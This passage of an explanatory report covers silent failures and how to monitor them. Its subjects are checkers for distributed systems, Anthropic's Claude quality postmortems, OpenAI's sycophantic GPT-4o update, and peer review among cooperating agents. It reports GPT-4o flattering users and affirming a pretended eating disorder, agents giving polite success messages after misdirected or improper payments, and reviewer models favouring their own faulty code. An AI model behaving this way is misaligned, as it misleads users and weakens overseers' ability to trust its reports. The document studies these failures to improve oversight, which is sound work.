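Panorama and OmegaGen both detect failures mainly through errors or delays. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) studies failures that produce no explicit error. A system's *semantics* are its guarantees about its results and state. In a silent semantic violation, the system breaks one of these guarantees but keeps running.

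ZooKeeper, for example, is supposed to delete certain entries when the client that created them disconnects. In one incident, a program that read messages from the Kafka messaging system crashed, but its ZooKeeper entry remained. Other programs found the entry and kept trying to connect to the crashed program.

The 2022 study distinguishes such violations from gray failures, on the grounds that gray failures still cause errors or timeouts somewhere. But the 2017 definition doesn't require an error, so a silent violation that an application notices can count as a gray failure.

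The researchers sampled 1,922 of 38,786 bug reports on nine widely used systems. In the sample, 747 reports described potential failures in production, and 268 of those were silent violations. The share of silent violations averaged 39% across the nine systems and ranged from 20% to 57%. The researchers analyzed 109 cases in depth, preferring those with enough information. Somebody had noticed every failure in the sample, so the true share of silent violations may be higher.

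In 87% of the 109 cases, the violated guarantee was stated in the documentation or in a configuration setting, so poor documentation was not the main cause. Most of the guarantees (68%) dated back to the system's first major stable release. Existing tests covered the guarantee in 73% of cases, but a typical test tried one example under one set of conditions, and the failure required different ones. In 40% of cases, the system met the guarantee at first and violated it later, so a single check at the start would have passed.

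In 34 cases, users explained how they discovered the problem. About a third ran into a harmless error in another request. The rest noticed something odd in a log, a file or the performance of another task. One group found deleted records in a database table they had never deleted anything from.

The database MongoDB had the lowest share of silent violations. It leaves many internal checks on in production and crashes when one fails, so a heartbeat can detect a failure that would otherwise be silent. Some users had occasional crashes after upgrading, but the developers preferred fixing the underlying bugs to turning the checks off.

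### Rules inferred from old bugs

When developers fix a silent violation, they usually add a regression test, which recreates the old failure and checks that the repair works. The same promise can still break later for another reason. Oathkeeper, the checker that Lou and colleagues proposed, tries to recover the promise from the test:

1. It runs the test on the repaired version and on the faulty version, and records function calls and changes of state in both.
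2. It compares the repaired version's record with 18 templates, such as "a *q* follows every *p*", and lists all the rules that hold.
3. It keeps only the rules that the faulty version broke.
4. It runs the system's other tests on the repaired version and discards any rule that fails in one of them.
5. It checks the remaining rules while the system is in production, and records an alert when one fails.

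Suppose the repaired version produces the events A, B, C, A, B and the faulty version produces A, B, C, A. The rule "a B follows every A" holds in the first run and fails in the second, so Oathkeeper keeps it. The rule "an A follows every C" holds in both, so Oathkeeper drops it. If A is the end of a client's session and B is the deletion of its entry, the first rule is close to ZooKeeper's guarantee.

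Oathkeeper produced 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka. The researchers then reproduced seven newer failures that violated related guarantees for different reasons. The rules caught six, in 0.91 seconds on average, and reduced the systems' throughput by 1.27%. In a separate trial, many rules never became active; in ZooKeeper, only 11% did. Of the rules that became active, between 4% and 12% raised false alarms, depending on the system.

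Six out of seven overstates Oathkeeper's performance, because the researchers chose newer failures that resembled the old ones. In a doctoral thesis, Lou described a harder test with 22 ZooKeeper failures. Oathkeeper inferred rules from one failure at a time, and Lou checked how many of the 22 those rules would catch. For 16 of the failures, the rules caught only the failure they came from, and for the other six, they caught a median of five failures.

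In Lou, Parikesit and colleagues' *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025), the rules again did poorly, catching only five of a broader set of 20 failures. The paper's new tool, T2C, caught 15, with a median detection time of 0.188 seconds. T2C reuses the checks programmers wrote for ordinary tests. For instance, one HDFS test takes a snapshot of a particular file, adds data to the file, and checks that the snapshot still has its original length. T2C replaces the file and the length with variables, so the check works on other files in production.

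This check caught a failure in which HDFS snapshots changed when they should have stayed fixed. Oathkeeper couldn't catch it, because the sequence of events was identical with and without the bug. But Oathkeeper's rules caught three of the five failures that T2C missed. T2C also depends on the quality of the existing tests. When the researchers added a test for one of the missed failures, T2C caught it.

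Researchers have also applied rule inference to AI, at least for training. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes TrainCheck, which infers rules that a deep-learning training run should follow and uses them to detect silent errors during the run.

Oathkeeper and T2C both need a promise that somebody has written down, at least as a test. The refund agent broke a promise that is easy to write down, that a refund should go to the account that paid for the order. The shop may still have left it out because it seemed too obvious, as with the 13% of broken promises in the 2022 study that nobody had documented. Once the rule exists, ordinary software can enforce it before the money leaves, without interpreting anything the model wrote.

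Oathkeeper probably wouldn't infer this rule, even from an earlier misdirected refund, because the agent calls the same tools in the same order whether or not the account is right. Only a value differs, as with the HDFS snapshots, so the shop needs a check that compares values, like T2C's. Rules about events would suit the scheduling agent, which made its calls in the wrong order.

For the expenses agent, even a written promise to pay only for conference activities would not be enough. The agent had already classed the sightseeing tour as a conference activity, so the tour would pass a simple check of that field.

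## Model quality that fell while evaluations looked normal: Claude and GPT-4o

Panorama, OmegaGen and Oathkeeper check for errors, delays and broken rules. A language model can get worse without causing any of these. Its answers still arrive on time and in fluent English, but more of them are wrong or harmful. Companies that run models measure quality mostly with evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with graded answers, and with feedback from users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published postmortems (accounts of what went wrong) about periods when their evaluations looked normal but their models were behaving badly.

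### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. By then, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. On September 17, the company published its explanation, Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models:

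| Bug | Claude models affected | Period | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 until the fix began to roll out on September 4 | Poorer answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to August 28 (Opus) or September 2 (Sonnet) | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku) or September 12 (Opus) | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

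The routing bug arose while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. Some shorter requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers, though Anthropic didn't explain why the servers handled short requests badly. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. It was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

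Anthropic didn't report what share of requests the other two bugs affected. For the routing bug, it estimated that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during the problem had at least one message sent to a wrong server. A small share of requests can affect many users if each of them sends a lot of messages. For example, if 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were clustered because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the next ones in the conversation probably did too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than you would expect from the overall share.

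The corrupted output came from a faulty configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer.

The token-selection bug was more complicated. To write each token, Claude computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from a shortlist of the likeliest. The shortlist is just long enough for its probabilities to add up to a set total, typically 99% or 99.9%. Suppose the next word in a sentence about France should be "Paris", with a probability of 95%. If "Paris" drops off the shortlist, Claude has to choose among words that together had a 5% chance. Anthropic traced how this could happen:

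1. Claude computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the TPU, converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers for speed. Different operations could then disagree about which token was the likeliest, and that token sometimes vanished.
2. In December 2024, engineers noticed the problem at a setting where Claude should always pick the likeliest token. They added a workaround.
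3. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing that it was no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly. For some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

In Huang and colleagues' terms, the bug in the shortcut was latent for months because the workaround suppressed its effects. Once exposed, it was still hard to find because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

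InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Hearn objected that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations. A unit test could have compared the shortcut's result with an exact one, without judging the quality of Claude's prose. But a simple test might have missed the bug, because exposing it required the right batch size and surrounding operations.

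### What the evaluations averaged away

Before the incident, Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also tried the model themselves and released changes to a small group first. The company conceded that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

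The evaluations looked normal partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a line with a syntax error gets an error message and can repair the line. An evaluation that grades only the finished program will then record a success, even though a user saw the agent make an error it would not normally make.

Averaging can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally solves 80% of the tasks in an evaluation, and that a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed. (Anthropic published no such figures.) With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by only 0.08 points. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it falls by 1.6 points. But the score on 1,000 tasks varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so even the worst hour's drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting the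 0.08-point drop would take about a million tasks. Yet a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would face the full 10-point drop on every message.

That calculation assumes that the evaluation's requests are routed like everyone else's. Anthropic's evaluations may often have bypassed that routing, since one remedy the company announced was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

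Users' conversations contained evidence that the evaluations lacked, but privacy and security controls limited Anthropic's engineers' access to them, especially to those that users had not submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Users' reports were confusing because three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

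Anthropic also announced the recovery too early. On September 9, it reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two issues, which detailed user reports had helped it isolate. Three days later, again prompted by user reports, it added that the second issue also affected Opus 3. The routing fix, which the log already described as complete, did not reach the last of Amazon's servers until September 18.

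Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

About half a year later, users of Claude Code began complaining that it had become less capable. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had lowered the agent's default "effort" after users objected to how many tokens it used. Fortune (2026) reported that many users complained the company had not made this change clear, and that some people, including competitors, suspected Anthropic of saving on scarce computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned another theory, that users noticed the agent's flaws more because they had grown used to it, and that its abilities had not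 declined.

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, Laurenzo argued that the agent's estimated depth of reasoning had fallen sharply from February onward, while signs of poor work had increased. Laurenzo, an affected user, had computed a behavioral health signal across thousands of sessions, which is much harder to dismiss as a change in the user's mood than a remark that Claude seems worse.

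Anthropic published its own findings on April 23 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again found three causes, this time in the product built around the model. The earliest dated from March 4, so the postmortem doesn't account for a decline that began in February.

**Less reasoning by default.** Claude can reason before it answers or acts, and the effort setting controls how much. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium, because at high effort the agent sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

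The evaluations did detect a loss of quality here, but Anthropic and its users disagreed about whether the gain in speed was worth it. This is an intrinsic case in Mogul's sense, because the dispute is about what level of service the system should deliver. The change would have looked like an improvement in operational health signals, since delays and token use both fell.

**Lost reasoning after a break.** Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the agent can later see why it edited a file or called a tool. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a period of inactivity, the text leaves the cache and the system has to process it again. On March 26, Anthropic released a change intended to reduce this reprocessing. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the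 old reasoning once and then carry on normally.

Because of a bug, it also cleared the old reasoning on every later turn. If someone left a task over lunch and came back, the agent kept only its most recent block of reasoning. If the person then sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current step. It continued to work, but it repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools.

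The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so an evaluation that runs each task without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on April 10.

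This bug did show up in operational data, as cache misses. Each time Claude Code dropped reasoning, the new request no longer matched the cached text, so the system had to process more of it from scratch. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. The refund run in the first section cost the normal amount, but an alert on cache misses in resumed sessions might have led engineers to this bug.

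Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. The model tended to write at length, so the company had added an instruction to Claude Code that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

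### Whether Anthropic had applied the earlier lessons

The 2026 postmortem doesn't mention the promises of 2025, so outsiders can judge whether Anthropic kept them only by what happened. Some things went better than in 2025. Anthropic began investigating in early March, soon after the first change, and immediately confirmed that the servers running the models were not at fault. In 2025, the first bug had been active for about three weeks before the investigation started. The company didn't explain how it ruled out the servers so quickly, but the continuous evaluations in production that it promised in 2025 would have made this easier.

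Anthropic again found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations again did not reproduce what users described. Its broader evaluations could detect the harm from the word limit, but Anthropic ran them only after releasing the limit. It seems to have applied the earlier lessons more to the model servers than to the harness around the model. All three causes in 2026 lay outside the model, so testing the model alone is not enough for an agent.

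Anthropic's staff also used a different version of Claude Code from the one its customers used. The company said more employees would now use the exact public version. It also promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the agent's system prompt, and to release more slowly any change that might reduce the agent's intelligence.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users' symptoms varied widely depending on when they used the agent and which features they relied on. A company that waits for consistent complaints will therefore respond late. Waiting also reduces users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

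### GPT-4o and the reward for pleasing users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

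The behavior came from training, not from a faulty server or a bug in the code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights determine what the model learns to favor.

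For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer does, 7.5 to 6.5. The answers and their ratings haven't changed, but training now pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or formula.

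OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

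### Good ratings and uneasy testers

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared data, generally looked good, including those for behavior, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, a group that doesn't include someone seeking approval for a bad decision.

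OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But training had already rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so a test that counted thumbs-ups was hardly an independent check. If the model had learned to flatter users, that harmful behavior would raise its score.

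Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good evaluations and ratings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's observer consisted of evaluations, ratings and human testers, and the testers did sense a problem. The company still judged the model healthy because it gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease. It then promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding evaluations for sycophancy.

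OpenAI recognized the problem within days of releasing the update. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Complaints from users, whom OpenAI thanked, had helped reveal a problem that the average rating didn't show. Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the longer one to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

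### Approval as a health signal

Users noticed a decline in Claude that Anthropic's evaluations missed, but with GPT-4o the average user's approval was the misleading signal. A user who enjoyed the flattery would have judged the system healthy, as OpenAI did. Among the four combinations of verdicts, that one is "healthy, or a minor latent fault", though the harm may not have been minor. The case became a gray failure only because some people recognized the flattery as a fault. Panorama's majority vote would not have helped, since most of those reporting might well have been satisfied.

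Complaints and approval should therefore be weighed differently. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that everything went right, because people can approve of an answer that misleads them. Complaints can mislead too, as the theory about users growing accustomed to Claude illustrates, and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort partly because of complaints about slowness. The reports most useful to Anthropic were specific and reproducible, so engineers could test them without determining how satisfied people were overall.

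The April 2025 incident involved GPT-4o as a chat model, not an agent acting on its own, and the harm came from what people read and might then do. But the same weakness affects agents if their operators train them on users' ratings or use the ratings to monitor them. A chatbot's user can judge the whole answer, while someone who gives an agent a task may see only its closing message and may rate it before the outcome is known. In the refund example, J. Novak would probably give a thumbs-up to the polite confirmation, five days before discovering that no money had arrived.

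Waiting five days before asking for a rating would help with the refund, but not with the expenses agent that paid for a sightseeing tour. The employee got a free tour and has every reason to be satisfied. The employer paid for it but was never asked for a rating.

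## Degraded agents in a network of cooperating agents

When several agents work on a task together, each one's output usually passes through another agent before it reaches a user, so the next agent could catch a bad answer early. Panorama already had programs report on the components they called. However, an ordinary program recognizes little beyond errors, delays and malformed replies, whereas a language model can read an answer and judge whether it is correct. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose agents review each other's work and stop giving tasks to agents whose work has become worse.

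MeshHeal applies the term gray failure to agents. An agent has a gray failure if it still responds, follows the protocol and returns well-formed replies, but solves some tasks worse than it normally would. Only a lasting decline counts, because healthy agents also make mistakes. The J. Novak refund would not qualify unless the agent kept making such errors. MeshHeal's definition leaves out the disagreement between two parties that was central to the 2017 definition. A gray failure in MeshHeal lasts until the agent recovers, whereas under the 2017 definition it ends once the observer detects it.

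### Hidden health and excluded agents

No central coordinator runs the network. Each agent has certain abilities and can communicate only with its neighbors. A task arrives at a random agent, which does the part that matches its abilities and passes the rest toward the nearest agent with an ability the task still needs. In one recorded run, the task was to count the musical instruments in a list that also contained vegetables. One agent picked out the instruments, and another counted them.

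During any task, an agent is either healthy or degraded, but the network can't observe this directly. It keeps its own estimate, which is *normal*, *watched* or *isolated*. An isolated agent gets no ordinary work, though it still relays messages. Suppose an agent degrades at task *b* and recovers at task *r*. Chen and colleagues measure three things:

- The detection delay is *c* − *b*, where *c* is the first task at which the network has isolated the agent.
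- Closure means that the agent stays isolated from *c* until *r*.
- The reintegration delay is *u* − *r*, where *u* is the task at which the agent returns to normal routing and stays there.

### Reviewing the answer, then the agent

A single bad answer can spoil the current task, but it is weak evidence that the agent has deteriorated. MeshHeal therefore uses each review score on two timescales. On the fast one, it decides whether to use the answer:

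1. A normal neighbor with the relevant ability scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls. The median is the initial score.
2. Two reviewers examine the output if the initial score is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.55, or if the agent is watched or isolated. They score it separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores becomes the final score, *q*. Without this step, *q* is the initial score.
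3. If *q* is above 0.40, the network accepts the output. Otherwise the reviewers draft corrections, and one reviewer combines them into a replacement. The low score still counts against the agent that wrote the original.

In one case, a degraded agent received the coordinates of a drawing with three distinct corners and confidently described a hexagon. One reviewer scored it 0 and the other 0.5. After reading each other's reasons, both scored it 0, and their replacement correctly identified a triangle.

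On the slow timescale, MeshHeal compares the agent with its normal neighbors over many tasks. It first calculates how far each output falls short of theirs:

*x* = *q̄* − *q*

Here *q̄* is the average of the neighbors' recent mean scores for the same type of task and the same ability. This prevents an agent from looking bad just because its tasks are hard. MeshHeal then averages the agent's last eight shortfalls to get *x̄* and compares the result with the normal neighbors' own mean shortfalls:

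*z* = (*x̄* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*, 0.10)

Here *m* is the median of the neighbors' mean shortfalls, and *p* is their 25th percentile. The denominator measures how much healthy agents vary. It uses only the lower half of the range because degraded agents that the network hasn't yet detected would widen the upper half.

Once it has three comparable scores, MeshHeal marks an agent as watched if *z* reaches 1.2 and isolates it if *z* is at least 2 on two consecutive updates. An isolated agent would normally produce no new evidence, so after every ten tasks it becomes eligible for a trial task, called a recovery probe. Two reviewers always check its result. The agent returns to watched when *z* falls below 2, and to normal when *z* is below 1.2 on a later update.

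### Three agents, one degraded

Suppose that agents A, B and C all solve geometry problems, with recent average scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90. C then degrades, and its outputs score only 0.20. A and B average 0.90, so each bad output has a shortfall of 0.70, while C's earlier shortfalls were about zero. The mean shortfalls of A and B are −0.03 and 0.03, which gives a median of 0 and a spread so small that the minimum denominator of 0.10 applies. With A's and B's figures held fixed, C's record develops like this:

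| Bad outputs among C's last eight | Mean shortfall | *z* | Network's estimate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0875 | 0.88 | Normal |
| 2 | 0.1750 | 1.75 | Watched |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 2.63 | Watched, first time above 2 |
| 4 | 0.3500 | 3.50 | Isolated |

The reviewers replace even the first bad output, because 0.20 is below the limit of 0.40, but the network needs four bad outputs to decide that C itself has a problem.

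C takes longer to return because *z* falls below 2 only when at most two of the last eight outputs are bad. This requires six good probes, which span at least 50 tasks because probes are at least ten tasks apart.

### How well MeshHeal worked

Chen and colleagues tested a network of six agents, with three agents for each ability, on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions from the benchmarks BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Healthy agents used GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly strong open model. The researchers degraded two of the six by switching them to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, without changing anything else. They had found that telling a model in its instructions that it was unreliable at something hardly limited what it could do.

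Each run had 252 tasks with all agents healthy and then 252 different tasks with two degraded. The researchers ran five such sequences per benchmark and gave the same tasks, models and faults to five other systems:

| System | How it handles bad work | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | Peer review and isolation | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
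| Symphony | Three parallel plans and a vote | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | Three teams, filtering and a vote | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | Avoids agents with a poor reputation | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | Adapts routes to past results | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | A central manager delegates | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

MeshHeal beat Symphony by more on cost than on accuracy. Its slight improvement after the degradation is within the variation between runs. AutoGen's result is weak evidence about central managers in general, because one of the two degraded agents was the manager that every task had to pass through.

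In a second experiment, the two agents degraded and recovered at different times. MeshHeal isolated them after an average of 8.0 and 12.4 tasks (range 2 to 22). In all five runs, both agents stayed isolated until they recovered, and they returned to normal routing about 45 tasks later. None of the other systems fully isolated a degraded agent. In larger networks of up to 576 agents, MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent, even when each agent had only about five neighbors. By design, every agent in these networks had a healthy neighbor able to review its work.

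Comparing agents with their peers worked better than judging each by its own scores. On one pair of models, a fixed score limit isolated all four healthy agents along with the two degraded ones. Peer comparison made no mistakes on either of the two pairs tested.

The replacements were less reliable. The reviewers fixed 15 of the 32 wrong final answers they received, and made one of 32 correct answers wrong.

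### Faults that peers cannot see

The degradation in these experiments was severe. In a separate BBH test, the small model answered about 20% of questions correctly, while the strong one answered more than 80% correctly. Reviewers' scores averaged 0.89 for healthy agents' outputs and 0.08 for degraded agents' outputs, so the two were easy to distinguish. MeshHeal could miss a smaller decline. An agent reaches a *z* of 1.2 only if its mean shortfall is at least 0.12 above its neighbors' median, so an agent whose scores fell by 0.10 would usually still be classified as normal.

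If all the agents get worse together, their shortfalls stay near zero and MeshHeal isolates none of them. Hadoop had the same weakness when one slow network card delayed every task equally. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires that normal neighbors still represent healthy performance. A bad update to a model that all the agents share would break that condition and also weaken the reviewers.

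Some answers are hard for any reviewer to check. MeshHeal instructs reviewers to give a score of 0.50 if they cannot verify the work. That is above the limit of 0.40, so the network accepts the answer. If no reviewer can verify a whole type of task, every agent gets about 0.50 for it and none scores below the limit.

Reviewers also do much worse when the errors come from capable models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review code that coding agents had submitted as complete. Half of the submissions failed hidden tests. The reviewers judged correctly 53% of the time; guessing would have given 50%. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

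Those three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they may have been more lenient toward familiar work. Either way, an agent's review of a copy of itself is a weaker check than it appears.

Review agents can do better than this on code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent flagged the file containing the defect in 91.9% of cases and diagnosed the defect correctly in 75%. These figures measure how many defects a reviewer finds, whereas Cuadron and Gupta also counted objections to sound code. Review agents in both kinds of task can be misled by what they read. In one case, an agent assumed the defective line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

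### How often agents fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents working in sequence both failed on the same task. They ran 6,000 generated tasks for each combination of models and scored the results with fixed rules instead of another model. When both agents used Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Both agents failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

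Some of this overlap may have occurred because the second agent received the first one's bad work. But in another test, where agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, the overlap for two copies of one model was still about 83%. Using a different model for one agent reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. The models in the main tests were small, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

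More accurate models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

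Agents with tools show the same pattern. *Taxi* (2026) describes four agents, built on models from three companies, that searched code to decide whether 2,737 security warnings were genuine. All four were wrong on the same 574 warnings, while independent errors would have overlapped on about 120. Nearly half of the 574 came from one project whose answer key may be faulty. Without that project, all four were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65.

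A formula for correlated votes shows how much this weakens a panel. If *k* reviewers have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth less than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

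MeshHeal's two reviewers ran on the same model. If their errors were as strongly correlated as the failures in Bhardwaj and colleagues' same-model test (0.916), the pair would be equivalent to 1.04 independent reviewers. Still, the second reviewer seemed to help, since removing it lowered accuracy on BBH after degradation from 90.0% to 86.5%. Discussing an answer and combining two corrections may be useful even if the reviewers' first judgments are nearly the same.

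Separate conversations don't fully solve the problem either. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a checking agent can inherit a misunderstanding by reading the first agent's code or explanation, and that two copies of one model also share their training. A test against the real system is less likely to repeat the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents endorsed a security flaw that did not exist, and that a single test then refuted it.

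### The confirmation that nobody sent

Peer review also needs an output to review, and a skipped step leaves none. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, compared three ways of choosing an agent's next tool when some tools are down:

- In a ReAct loop, the language model decides what to do after every result.
- In a workflow built with the LangGraph framework, a programmer fixes the steps and fallbacks in advance.
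- Bholani's own router treats the tools as a map and calculates the cheapest route to the goal. If a tool fails, the router gives it an infinite cost and calculates again. It asks the language model for help only if no route is left.

The router and the ReAct loop each handled all 19 scenarios correctly, but the router needed only 9 calls to the language model, while the ReAct loop needed 123. The LangGraph workflow handled 16 and failed silently in the other three, each time because several tools were down at once.

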